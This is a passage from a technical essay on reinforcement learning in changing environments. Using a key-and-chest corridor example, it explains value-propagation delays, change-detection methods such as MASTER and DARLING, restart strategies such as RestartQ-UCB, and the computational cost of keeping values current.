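Xu and colleagues instead extend the return through each recorded action only if its stored value is at least as high as that of the best of several alternatives. Most of the resulting returns were only one or a few steps long, yet the method did better than fixed-length returns on the hardest long tasks. They tested it with rewards that did not change. If the rewards had just changed, the stored values might be out of date, so the agent could extend or cut its returns in the wrong places.

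### Is the delay exponential?

Under the binomial formula, the delay is proportional to distance. However, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) claim in *RUDDER* that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs grows exponentially with the delay of the reward.

Their theorem concerns an agent whose stored values all start at 0 and whose only reward comes at the end. An action i steps before the last one gets its first update no earlier than i episodes after the last action does, and that update is α^(i+1) times the reward. For the key, nine steps before the last state, the factor is α¹⁰, or one ten-billionth when α = 0.1, which agrees with the binomial formula. They also prove that eligibility traces shrink as (γλ)^k over k steps, so a reward's direct effect on distant states fades exponentially too.

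However, a tiny first update doesn't have to mean an exponentially long wait. In the corridor, later updates are far larger because the neighbouring values have shifted by then, and the key's value is halfway to its new value by episode 97. Similarly, with traces and λ = 0.9, a key 100 states from the chest has a trace of only 0.00003 when the chest turns out to be empty. But the correction can travel part of the way in one episode and continue from there in the next, so the key's value would be halfway to its new value after about 100 episodes, compared with about 1,000 for one-step updates.

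Arjona-Medina and colleagues make their claim about agents that travel along varying paths. They explicitly exclude the corridor's case, which has a fixed step size and a single repeated path. Their proof establishes the size of the first update and the decay of the traces, but neither is enough to show that the total number of updates must be exponential.

The delay can be exponential if the step size shrinks too quickly. In *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) study a step size of 1/t, where t counts the updates, which makes a stored value the plain average of all its past targets. They prove that learning time can then grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. If the step size shrinks more slowly, as 1/t^ω with ω between ½ and 1, the growth is only polynomial.

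We can see why by letting the coin's probability of heads fall as 1/t. Suppose all ten values in the corridor are correct and the step size has reached 1/1,000 when the chest becomes empty. State 1 needs another 1,000 episodes to get halfway, just like the slot machine with the plain average. Each additional head then takes longer than the last, because the total number of episodes has to grow by a factor of about e, or 2.7, each time. The key's value needs ten heads, so it gets halfway only after nearly 16 million episodes. An agent that keeps its step size constant to follow changes therefore also avoids the worst delays at earlier steps.

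Arjona-Medina and colleagues also show that when values are estimated from full returns, randomness in the outcome at one step adds to the variance of the estimates for all the earlier states that can lead to it. Where many routes lead to the same place, the number of affected states can at first grow exponentially with the delay.

They propose redistributing the reward. A neural network learns to predict an episode's total return from the whole sequence of states and actions, and each action receives the amount by which it changed the prediction. Ideally, no expected future reward remains, so an action's value can be learned by averaging its immediate redistributed reward, as in a bandit. If picking up the key determines whether the agent will get the chest's reward, the key gets the credit immediately. A detector could then monitor the key's own reward stream. But after the chest empties,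 the redistributed reward will be wrong until the network learns from complete episodes that keys no longer lead to reward.

### The same problem in language models

Developers who train language models on mathematics problems face the same delay. The model writes a long chain of reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it receives a reward only after the last token, based on whether the answer is correct. In a common method called proximal policy optimization (PPO), a second network, the value model, predicts the final reward from each point in the text. These predictions help determine which tokens to make more likely.

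Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, note that the usual setting of λ = 0.95 makes the reward signal fade by 5% per token, so 0.6% of it remains after 100 tokens and practically none after 1,000. Repetition helps less here than in the corridor, because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. They therefore trained the value model on full returns, with λ = 1. On problems from a US mathematics competition, this raised the model's score from 29.4% to 41.9%.

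The updates to the language model itself used a λ below 1. With λ set to 1 there as well, the score fell back to 29.4%. Apparently, the value model could learn from noisy targets, but the language model needed less variable ones. The best λ therefore depends on which part of the system is learning, as well as on the distance to the reward.

In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a whole response as a single action in a bandit problem and predict one number per prompt, the chance of a correct answer. Every token in the response gets the same credit or blame. With a small model, this gave an average score of 48.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for standard PPO, which also used λ = 1. If the developers changed which answers earned reward, the change would affect the credit for the first and last tokens at the same time. The method stores no values for intermediate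 steps that could go out of date, but it can't distinguish a useful step from a useless one in the same response except by comparing many responses.

### When the agent stops visiting

All of these delays are based on the assumption that the agent keeps walking the corridor. Singh and Dayan list the conditions under which temporal-difference and Monte Carlo estimates are known to converge to the true values, and one is that the agent visits every state infinitely often. An agent that chooses where to go might not do this.

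Suppose the agent can take a job elsewhere at the start of each episode that pays 0.9 immediately, and it always picks the option with the higher stored value. While the chest is full, it goes for the key. After the chest empties, the one-step agent with α = 0.1 makes 64 fruitless trips before the key's value drops below 0.9, and loses 57.6 in pay. It then takes the job and never returns to the corridor, so the key's stored value stays at about 0.9, although its true value is 0.

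The frozen value does no harm as long as the job's reward stays at 0.9. But if that reward drops to 0.8 and the agent learns this, the key looks better again, and the agent makes another ten trips to the empty chest. In general, such an agent stops correcting the key's value once it falls below the value of the next best option. With full returns, the agent would switch to the job after only two empty trips, but the key's value would still freeze, at 0.81.

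The key's value can also stay at exactly 1 while the agent repeatedly finds the chest empty. Suppose a side door opens onto state 3, and the agent starts using it every time. After 100 visits to the empty chest, the stored values of states 1 to 3 are practically 0. The agent has not passed through states 4 to 10, so their values are still 1. Eligibility traces and full returns don't help, because they update only the states the agent visited in that episode. If the agent later starts from the key again, it will need another 67 trips to bring the key's value down to half. To correct that value without walking the corridor, it would have to replay the route from memory or simulate it.

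## What detectors watch in problems with many steps

The key can also become worthless while the chest is still full, for example if a rockfall blocks the corridor between states 5 and 4 and there is no way around it. Opening the chest would still give a reward of 1, and every other action would still give 0, so no reward distribution changes. The rockfall changes a transition, because a step forward from state 5 now leaves the agent where it is. The key's true value drops from 1 to 0, just as it does when the chest becomes empty.

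A detector that monitored every reward in the corridor would never raise an alarm after the rockfall. The agent no longer gets past state 5, so the reward histories for states 4 to 1, including the one for opening the chest, stop growing. The new entries for the key and states 9 to 5 are still zeros. Without discounting, each failed step also gives a temporal-difference error of zero, since 0 + V(5) − V(5) = 0. The first evidence of the change is an error of −1 on the last step, when a time limit ends the episode.

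### Four possible signals

The simplest signal is the total reward per episode. It falls from 1 to 0 in both cases, so the cumulative-sum test, with the settings used earlier for the chest, raises an alarm after eight episodes. But the alarm doesn't show where the change happened, and the total includes the noise from every step. If each of the ten steps gives a random extra reward of 0.5 or −0.5, the total has ten times the variance of the chest's own reward, and a detector needs roughly ten times as many samples. The total also shifts when the agent explores or gets better at the task, even if the environment stays the same.

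A detector can instead monitor the reward for each action in each state. This detects and locates the empty chest but misses the rockfall. Monitoring transitions catches the rockfall but misses the empty chest. The detector can record a 1 when a step forward from state 5 leads to state 4 and a 0 when it doesn't. After the rockfall the 1s become 0s, as they would for a slot machine that stops paying.

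The fourth signal is value. The agent never observes value directly, and its stored value for the key is a poor substitute because one-step updates take 97 episodes to move it halfway to its new level. A detector that monitors value therefore has to estimate it again from recent data.

| Signal | Chest becomes empty | Rockfall blocks the corridor | Half the reward moves from the chest to state 3 |
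|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward per episode | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | stays at 1 |
| Reward for opening the chest | 1 → 0 | no new data | 1 → 0.5 |
| Chance that a step forward from state 5 leads to state 4 | stays at 1 | 1 → 0 | stays at 1 |
| True value of the key | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | stays at 1 |

None of these signals reveals a change in a place the agent never visits.

### MASTER and the broken guarantee

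*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents MASTER, a method that monitors total reward. MASTER wraps an existing learning algorithm that must have a guarantee for environments that don't change. Before each episode, the algorithm outputs an optimistic estimate of the best total reward available, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is that, with high probability, this estimate is never below the true best, and that over t episodes the average estimate exceeds the average reward by at most a margin ρ(t). The margin shrinks as t grows, but no faster than 1/√t. If the results break the guarantee, the environment has probably changed.

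MASTER schedules copies of the algorithm with different lifespans, many of them starting at random times. The copy with the shortest lifespan at any moment chooses the actions and learns from the results. Short-lived copies are there to catch large changes quickly, and long-lived ones to catch small changes. MASTER restarts everything if either of two things happens:

- A copy finishes its run with an average reward that is at least 9ρ̂ above the lowest recent estimate, so the environment is better than the algorithm thought possible.
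- The average estimate is at least 3ρ̂ above the average reward, so the agent is earning much less than the guarantee allows.

Here ρ̂(t) = 6(log₂T + 1) · ln(T/δ) · ρ(t), where T is the planned number of episodes and δ is a small allowed probability of failure.

The empty chest and the rockfall should both set off the second test, since the agent expects about 1 and gets 0. But Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) noticed in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that the thresholds are usually too high to reach. Estimates and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between them can't exceed 1. In a run of 50,000 episodes, the formulas give thresholds of at least 43 for the first test and 14 for the second, even under the most favourable assumptions. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that T must be at least 1.24 billion before both tests can work.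 By the same formulas, the second test alone becomes possible at about 80 million. With the margin that Wei and Luo propose for bandits, even a bandit with two options needs 143 billion rounds.

Problems with many steps are even worse. In the paper on DARLING, Gerogiannis and colleagues apply the same argument to problems small enough for a table of values and get a minimum of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes. Running that many would take more than 450,000 years at a million episodes per second. The minimum is 7.7 × 10²⁰ episodes for the simplest problems in their own experiments.

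MASTER still adapts a little without alarms, because new copies keep starting at random. In bandit simulations by Gerogiannis and colleagues, it behaved much like a method that restarts at random times, and methods with ordinary change detectors consistently did better. Wei and Luo proved that MASTER's regret grows at the best possible rate, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With those included, the bound guarantees nothing until T passes 4 × 10¹⁴, because for smaller T it is larger than the total reward at stake.

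Gerogiannis and colleagues also claim that the proof contains an error. MASTER makes independent random draws at the start of each block of episodes to decide when copies will start. The proof assumes that the block is still running in round t, but still uses the original probability that a copy starts in that round. However, a block ends when a test raises an alarm, and alarms depend on which copies have run. They conclude that the regret bound could be invalid and doubt that there is an easy fix.

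This objection may be answerable. Whether the block is still running in round t depends only on the tests before round t. A copy due to start in round t can't have affected those tests, so its chance of starting should be the same as before. Another assumption in the same step involves an estimate from round t, which a new copy could change, so the proof may need a correction there, but that would be a much smaller problem than an invalid bound. The dispute also matters for *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022), which builds on MASTER and uses a similar test of whether estimated regret has become too large. The finding about the thresholds doesn't depend on this dispute.

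### How DARLING works

DARLING is also a wrapper around an existing learning algorithm, but it monitors rewards and transitions directly. For each combination of state, action and step, it keeps the reward history described earlier and one transition history per possible next state. If an action leads to state 4, DARLING adds a 1 to the history for state 4 and a 0 to the histories for the other states. With S states, A actions and H steps, it keeps SAH reward histories and S²AH transition histories.

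Each history is now like the payouts of one slot machine, so DARLING can run the likelihood-ratio test from the bandit methods on each one. In the corridor, the new entries in the history for "forward from state 5 leads to state 4" would change from ones to zeros. After 50 ones, with the threshold that Gerogiannis and colleagues use for 50,000 episodes, the third zero raises an alarm. When any history raises an alarm, DARLING restarts the learner and empties every history at the end of the episode.

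The data for these tests come only from probing episodes, which DARLING inserts at regular intervals. In a probing episode the agent acts at random from start to end, so it sometimes reaches places that the learner no longer visits. DARLING withholds the results from the learner, which therefore learns only from its own choices, as its original guarantee requires. This also lets the proof treat learning and detection as independent.

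This separation slows detection in the corridor. The agent finds the chest empty in every ordinary episode, but DARLING doesn't use those observations for detection. Suppose each state offers two actions, and only one moves the agent forward or, at the end, opens the chest. A random agent makes all ten correct choices in 1 out of 1,024 probing episodes on average, so it would take about 3,000 probing episodes to see the empty chest three times. A cumulative-sum test on the ordinary episodes needs eight episodes to detect the change.

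### Its guarantee and the matching limit

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that with a suitable learner, detector and probing rate, DARLING's regret over T episodes with N changes is at most of order

√(SAH³NT)

apart from logarithmic factors. It doesn't need to know N in advance. MASTER's bound, if its proof holds, is larger by a factor of H.

They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so for every algorithm there is some problem on which it does at least this badly. The rewards never change in the problems they construct for this proof, which shows that changes in transitions alone can make the problem this hard. The agent chooses when to enter a branching tree and which leaf and action to take, then lands in either a good state, which gives rewards later in the episode, or a bad state, which gives none. One known choice is slightly more likely than the rest to lead to the good state.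 In some periods another choice is better still, and the proof gives this advantage to the choice the algorithm tries least often.

DARLING's upper bound depends on two conditions. One is that, under random actions, the agent reaches every state at every step with at least some probability p. The natural reading is to count only the states the agent could be in at each step, because no problem with more than one state can meet the condition literally. At step 1, the agent can only be in its starting state. On the natural reading, p is 1/512 in the two-action corridor, which is the chance of reaching state 1 at step 10.

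The other condition is that changes are far enough apart for DARLING to detect one and then collect a new baseline before the next. If a fraction α of episodes are probing episodes, collecting n samples for one history takes roughly An/(pα) episodes. In the corridor, each sample takes roughly 1,024 probing episodes, with many ordinary episodes between them. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions limit how far the guarantee is free of prior knowledge.

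DARLING can't keep a history for each state if there are infinitely many. Another version handles problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features. It first acts at random, then monitors only d frequently visited state-action pairs at each step. Its regret bound is of order d√(H³NT), again with a matching lower bound and similar conditions.

### DARLING's experiments

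Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten benchmarks, five of them small enough for tables, with 50,000 episodes per run. In the tests with abrupt changes, the environment stayed the same for 76, 660 or about 5,700 episodes on average, which gave up to 659 changes per run. Some benchmarks changed rewards and others changed transitions. In one, an agent walks through four rooms with two goals, whose rewards of 1 and 0.25 swap at each change. Like the key, the doorways always have a reward of 0, but their value depends on which goal lies behind them. In another, each change alters which action leads the agent deeper into a chain of states, so the transitions change too.

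DARLING collected the most reward in every test with abrupt changes. It also did well when the environment drifted gradually, and in the tabular problems it beat a method that had prior knowledge of the changes. Nearly all of these tests did not meet the theory's conditions.

It is less clear that change detection was responsible for this success. According to the published formula, until its first restart DARLING uses a probing rate of

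α = √(SAH) / (2√T · ln²T)

One benchmark is a combination lock with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps. With T = 50,000, the formula gives one probing episode in every 5,236, or ten in the whole run. A history can gain at most one entry per probing episode, so it can gain at most ten entries in the run. The likelihood-ratio test can't raise an alarm with fewer than 14. With 13 entries, even if the first half are all zeros and the second half all ones, the test result is at most 9.0, below the threshold of 9.3.

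So if the experiments used the published settings, DARLING could not have raised any alarms in that benchmark. In that case, its lead there must have come from something else, probably the learning algorithm inside the wrapper. In the other four table-sized benchmarks, the formula gives between 11 and 75 probing episodes per run, divided among many states and actions. MASTER's thresholds have a similar problem, although DARLING needs far fewer episodes to overcome it. Running the same learner without the detector would show how much the alarms contribute.

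### Bayesian detection and small changes

DARLING splits each transition into many yes-or-no histories. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) uses a detector that handles all the possible next states together. Bayesian change-point detection keeps a probability for each possible time since the last change, such as three observations or fifty. Each of these hypotheses predicts the next observation from the data since its supposed change, and those that predict well gain probability. After the rockfall, hypotheses with a recent change soon predict much better than the old ones. The method then restarts and discards the earlier data. The paper combines this detector with UCRL2, an algorithm that estimates transitions and rewards and plans optimistically within the remaining uncertainty.

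They also prove a limit on how fast any detector can be. If there are plenty of data from before the change and the probability of a false alarm is at most a small δ, the average delay is at least about

ln(1/δ) / KL(new, old)

where KL extends the function kl from the likelihood-ratio test to any number of outcomes.

Because of this limit, small transition changes are a problem over long distances. Suppose each of the ten steps in the corridor used to succeed with probability 0.95 and now succeeds with probability 0.9, and a failed step ends the episode. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives a delay of at least 223 attempts for a detector that monitors any one step. But the small losses multiply, so the key's true value falls from 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

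The limit is only 36 episodes for a detector that monitors the total reward. The total is crude, but it combines the effects of all ten changes. A detector can also combine the evidence from every step while recording which step it came from. For example, *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) applies a cumulative-sum test to a learned model's predictions of next states and rewards together. If the model's predictions were perfect, the limit for such a test here would be 34 episodes.

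### Testing the value function

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, test for changes in the optimal Q-function, which gives the value of taking each action in each state and then acting as well as possible. They chose this function because it completely determines the best policy. Their method uses existing data, so it doesn't choose any actions.

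The test approximates the Q-function with a combination of simple functions, using more of them as the data grows. It estimates the function by repeatedly applying one-step updates to the stored data, so a reward can affect the estimated values of much earlier steps without any new episodes. A cumulative-sum-type statistic then measures how much the function has shifted over time. The test sets the threshold for a significant shift by adding artificial random variation and measuring how much the statistic fluctuates. Li and colleagues test a series of possible change points to find the most recent change, so that a learning algorithm can use only the data from after it. The test can detect both sudden and gradual changes.

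In principle, this test could detect both the empty chest and the rockfall as changes at the key, because each reduces the optimal value of picking it up from 1 to 0. But it still needs data showing that the chest is empty or that the rocks have fallen. A thousand records of picking up the key would be useless to this test, as they are to a bandit detector, if they didn't include what happened next.

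The value test doesn't detect changes that leave optimal values the same, such as a change in which actions people tried most often when collecting the data. If the corridor were replaced by another of the same length, leading to an equally good chest, the key would keep its value and the agent should still pick it up. DARLING could raise an alarm and discard that correct value. But an alarm from the value test doesn't always mean that the agent should act differently, because doubling every reward changes the optimal Q-function without changing which actions are best.

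Li and colleagues applied the method to the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which a phone app sent activity prompts to newly qualified doctors. The reward was the doctor's step count. People may get used to prompts or tired of them, so a policy based on all the past data could keep sending messages that no longer help. In some medical specialties, detecting such changes and learning from more recent data gave an estimated improvement of about 100 steps per person per day.

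## What an alarm does to the stored values

Most methods respond to an alarm with a restart. DARLING, for instance, erases everything its learner has stored.

A restart erases every stored value, even for states the agent no longer visits, so it also erases the key's. In the side-door example, it would remove all seven outdated values at once. But the agent then has to relearn the key's value from new trips, as if it had never seen the key. How well it relearns depends on the number that replaces the erased value.

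### Resetting to the highest possible value

*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RestartQ-UCB, which at each restart sets every stored value to the most reward an agent could possibly collect from that point. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so in an episode of H steps, the value of any action at step h becomes H − h + 1. The corridor has ten steps, so the key's stored value jumps from 1 to 10, even if the chest has just become empty. An agent that reset every value to 0 instead might settle for the first option that gave any reward and never return to the corridor.

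The inflated values make the agent explore. It always takes the action with the highest stored value, and an action it has hardly tried still has its maximum. The agent updates each entry in stages. The first stage lasts H visits, and each later one is longer by a factor of about 1 + 1/H. At the end of a stage, the agent computes

average reward + average stored value of the next state + uncertainty bonus

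from that stage alone, and lowers the entry to the result if the result is smaller. It never raises an entry between restarts. If the agent has given up on the corridor and the chest then fills up again, it can find out only after the next restart.

If the corridor has a single route and we leave out the bonus, each stage lowers the key's value by 1, and the stages last 10, 11, 12 episodes and so on. With an empty chest, the value reaches 0 after ten stages, or 145 trips. One-step updates with α = 0.1 need 140 trips to make 90% of the same correction. So the restart removes the old value immediately, but the correct value still moves back from the chest one state at a time. The restart also undoes correct learning. If the agent knew nine similar corridors with full chests, it would need 126 trips through each to bring those keys from 10 back down to their earlier value of 1.

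RestartQ-UCB has no change detector. It restarts on a schedule, and Mao and colleagues set the number of stretches between restarts to

D = S^(−1/3) A^(−1/3) Δ^(2/3) H^(−2/3) T^(1/3)

for S states, A actions and T steps in total. The variation budget Δ is the sum of all changes in rewards and transition probabilities over the run, counting the largest change at each step. More change calls for more restarts, while a larger problem calls for fewer, since each restart then costs more relearning. With this schedule, the regret is at most of order S^(1/3) A^(1/3) Δ^(1/3) H T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a factor of H^(1/3).

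The schedule requires knowing Δ in advance. A second version, Double-Restart Q-UCB, treats the choice of D as a bandit problem. It runs the learner for a while with one candidate, scores that candidate by the reward collected, and gradually favours the candidates with the highest scores. This adds a term of order H^(3/4) T^(3/4) to the regret.

Scheduled restarts also work when there are too many states for a table. In *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020) restart a learner that estimates values from known features of each state and action. They note that simply transferring bandit methods to multi-step problems gives regret bounds that grow exponentially with H, the number of steps. This could happen if each sequence of actions is treated as a separate option, since two actions at each of ten steps already give 1,024 sequences.

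### Partial restarts

*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) criticises RestartQ-UCB for discarding everything it has learned and for restarting whether or not a restart is needed, and proposes three remedies.

A partial restart raises each stored value only by the most that the true value could have changed:

new Q = old Q + Δr + ½ Δp · Qmax

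Δr and Δp are the parts of the variation budget for rewards and transition probabilities. Qmax is the smaller of the largest optimal value at any later step before the change and the largest after it. The factor ½ is there because when one next state gains probability, others lose the same amount, so only half of the total change can favour better states.

When the chest becomes empty, one reward changes by 1 and no transition changes. Given exactly that budget, a partial restart raises the key's value from 1 to 2, while a full restart raises it to 10. Both move it in the wrong direction, since the true value has dropped to 0, but the partial restart can avoid pointless exploration. If the agent also has an option worth 2.5, it makes 108 trips down the corridor after a full restart before the key's value falls below 2.5, but none after a partial restart. If the best alternative is worth only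 0.9, both agents make the full 145 trips, because the 0 from the chest still moves back only one state per stage.

This works only if the agent knows the budget. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that the agent often won't know it, and that a deliberately high guess makes a partial restart much like a full one.

### Adaptive restarts

Adaptive restarts replace the schedule with a test of the agent's total reward. The method first measures how long learning takes by separately counting the updates that change the preferred action in a state and those that don't. If the count of updates that don't change it reaches H² first, learning is treated as finished, and the window length W is set to the number of episodes since the counters were last reset. If the other count reaches H² first, both counters are reset to 0.

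The method then compares three totals, each over W episodes: the reward during the first W episodes (r_L), the reward in the latest W (r_C) and the best reward in any window so far (r_B). With time for n more windows, it restarts if

n · r_C < r_L + (n − 1) · r_B

The left side is the reward the agent can expect if it carries on. The right side is the reward it can expect if it restarts, which requires one window of relearning and then, by the method's assumption, brings back the best reward.

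Suppose W is 100, the agent earned 40 while learning, and it later collected the full 100. With ten windows left, it restarts when r_C falls below 94, so the seventh empty chest triggers a restart. With one window left, it restarts only if r_C falls below 40, because relearning would use up the remaining time. With many windows left, the margin is so small that random variation could cause a restart. If the chest is permanently empty and there is nothing else to find, restarting can't bring back the old reward.

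Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that this test misses any change that doesn't lower the agent's rate of reward. Suppose the agent has given up on the empty chest and taken the job that gives a reward of 0.9. If the chest fills up again, the key is worth 1, but the agent still earns 0.9 per episode, so the test never triggers a restart. The test would also miss a subgoal that lost its value while the agent was earning its reward elsewhere. A scheduled restart would eventually expose both changes, and Nonaka and colleagues suggest occasional ones as a backup to the test.

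### Selective restarts

A selective restart comes closest to revising the key's value. At every step, the agent computes U, the reward it has just received plus the stored value of the next state, and compares it with U from its last visit to the same state, action and step. If the difference is at least β, the bound that partial restarts add to each value, the agent looks up the recorded transitions that led there and adjusts the entry for each earlier step h′ by

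± γ · β / (H − h′)

The sign is that of the change in U. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is larger for actions with higher stored values, and the division by H − h′ makes the adjustment smaller for earlier steps. (The main text states the condition on β the other way round, but the pseudocode has this version, which is the one that makes sense.)

In the single-route corridor, U at the last step drops from 1 to 0 the first time the chest is empty. If β is 1, this drop triggers the trace. The key is at step 1, so its value falls by 1/9, from 1 to 0.89, in that same episode.

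The table shows the key's stored value just after each method responds to the empty chest, when the true value is 0.

| Response | What triggers it | Key's stored value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One-step update | every step | 1 |
| Full restart (RestartQ-UCB) | a schedule | 10 |
| Partial restart | a schedule or the adaptive test | 2 |
| Selective restart | a large change in U at a later step | 0.89 |

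Only the selective restart uses the direction of the change. It also depends on the recorded path from the key to the chest, and these records last only until the current learning stage ends. An agent that had been using the side door would have no recent path from the key, so the key's value would stay at 1. Nonaka and colleagues describe the size of the adjustment as a heuristic that still needs a theoretical basis.

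### Tests of the three restarts

RandomMDP, one of two kinds of environment that Nonaka and colleagues used, has five states, five actions and five steps per episode. Its rewards and transitions are random. They shift towards a random target and, when they reach it, start shifting towards a new one. Rewards change in only ten of the 10,000 episodes in a run, while transitions change in about half.

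The other environment, the bidirectional diabolical combination lock, closely resembles the corridor. The agent's first action, which corresponds to picking up the key, takes it to one of two locks, where it must choose the correct action at every step. A mistake sends it to a state where it can get almost no reward. The final reward is 1 in one lock and 0.25 in the other, and there is no reward before that. In the abrupt version, the two final rewards swap every 1,001 episodes. In the gradual version, the probability that the first action leads to a particular lock changes slightly in every episode.

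Combining partial and adaptive restarts reduced RestartQ-UCB's regret by 74% in RandomMDP and 45% in the abrupt lock environment, where selective restarts reduced it by 91%. Under Mao and colleagues' formula, RestartQ-UCB would restart about every 380 episodes in RandomMDP. Nonaka and colleagues found that most of its restarts came when the agent could have kept earning the maximum reward without restarting.

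It is hard to tell how much of the 91% comes from selective restarts. Nonaka and colleagues added them to a different learner, RandomizedQ, which updates after every step instead of at the end of each stage, and did not test RandomizedQ alone. If β comes from the variation budget for the whole run, it is above 14 in the abrupt lock environment, where the total reward in an episode is at most about 1, so the restart trigger would never fire. The experiments must have used a smaller bound, perhaps one for a single stretch of the run, or else the learner produced the improvement without any restarts.

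The results cover only these two kinds of environment, with five runs per trial. The selective method drifted away from the best policy after thousands of episodes. All versions of RestartQ-UCB ran with a setting that removes the uncertainty bonus. This setting worked best in practice, but it invalidates the proof of the regret bound.

### The cost of keeping values current

An algorithm might avoid erasing stored values by correcting every affected value after each change. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, study how much computation this would take. Their algorithm has full access to the environment's rules and is told of every change immediately, so it doesn't need to detect changes or explore. It only has to maintain an approximation of the optimal value of the starting state.

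Each change affects one action in one state, and moves probability from one possible next state to another. Papadimitriou and Peng prove that, in the worst case, the average computing time per change over a long sequence must be nearly proportional to

S × A × H

unless the strong exponential time hypothesis is false. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, that is around a billion operations for each small change, ignoring constants.

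The proof uses a problem about comparing sets, called bichromatic maximum inner product. Given n sets B and n sets C, all drawn from a small pool of elements, the task is to tell whether some C lies entirely inside some B or every C has only a tiny overlap with every B. Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams (2017) showed in *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* that, under the same hypothesis, this takes time nearly proportional to n², about as long as comparing all the pairs.

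The agent chooses one of the sets B and moves to a state that represents a random element of it. Elements in the current set C lead to reward and the others don't, so the best choice is the B that overlaps most with C. The proof goes through the sets C one at a time, changing where the elements lead. There are few elements, so all n sets together take only slightly more than n changes. After the changes for each C, the optimal value at the start shows whether any B contains all of C. An algorithm with fast updates would therefore solve the set problem in much less than n² time, which contradicts the assumption that the problem is hard. Each change must therefore take time close to n on average, and the environment can fit nearly S × A × H sets B.

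A key's set can be much larger than C, so even the right key might rarely lead to a rewarded room. The construction therefore lets the agent choose again after landing in an unrewarded room. If each choice succeeds with probability 1/L, at least one of L choices succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 1/L)^L, which is always above 0.63. The optimal value is then at least H/4 in the first case and at most H/100 in the second, so a rough estimate is enough to distinguish the two cases.

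The proof changes only transitions and leaves all the rewards fixed. A small modification appears to cover changes in reward as well. The last action in each room could itself pay 1 or 0, depending on whether the room is in C. The values would be on a smaller scale, but the agent would face the same choice of keys. (This version has to count the work of solving the initial problem as part of the total.)

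Handling new actions takes much less computation. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose average time per added action grows with H and the required accuracy, but not with the number of states. A new action can raise optimal values but never lower them. The algorithm passes a rise back to earlier states only when it is large enough to matter, and each value can rise by that much only a limited number of times. Emptying a chest lowers values, so this argument doesn't apply.

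### The hypothesis is false

The strong exponential time hypothesis concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with at most k variables each. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis holds that for large k, no algorithm can do substantially better.

OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026 (Chukhin, 2026, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2^O(n log log n/√log n) for every fixed k. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n these algorithms are faster than c^n for any constant c > 1.

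Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem still holds, but it no longer rules out a fast way to update values. Under the theorem, such a method would give a k-SAT algorithm somewhat faster than 2^n, which would once have contradicted the hypothesis. Even faster k-SAT algorithms now exist, so the theorem's "unless" condition is met.

The new algorithms solve k-SAT, but they don't provide a fast way to update values, because the reduction doesn't work in that direction. Chukhin notes that a related conjecture is still open. It holds that the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether two lists of n binary vectors contain a pair with no 1 in the same position, takes nearly n² time. *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors*, a 2018 paper, links this problem to approximating maximum inner products. The conjecture might therefore provide a new basis for the theorem, but the approximation in the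 2018 paper allows a fixed error, whereas Papadimitriou and Peng need the gap between full containment and tiny overlap.

The conjecture has also lost some of its support. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refutes another assumption that researchers had used to argue that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard for moderately long vectors. But Chukhin proves without any such assumption that one restricted kind of circuit can't do much better than checking every pair. How much computation it takes to update values in the worst case is still an open question.

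### Restarting or updating

Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that their result favours restarts. If one small change can require about as much computation as solving the whole problem, careful updating gains little. They propose that an agent explore further after each change and start from scratch once this brings diminishing benefits.

Even if the theorem still had its original force, this would only partly support restarting. An agent that starts from scratch has to find the same optimal value, so the lower bound still applies. It saves computation only by waiting, because one restart after a thousand changes takes much less work than a thousand full recalculations. In the meantime, its values are out of date. The theorem also covers only computing time. A learning agent needs new episodes after a restart as well, such as the 126 trips it takes to relearn the value of each key whose chest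 never changed. Agents that learn from a buffer of old experience can avoid some of this relearning by deleting only the records near the change.

In the hard problem, a single room can be in the sets of a large share of the keys, so changing where it leads affects all their values at once and may change the best choice at the start. A chain like the corridor avoids this worst case because each state has only one state before it. The empty chest changes ten values, and an agent that knows the route can correct them with ten subtractions, even if the environment has a million other states. The one-step learner takes far longer because it has no record of the route.

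## Recomputing values with a learned model of the environment

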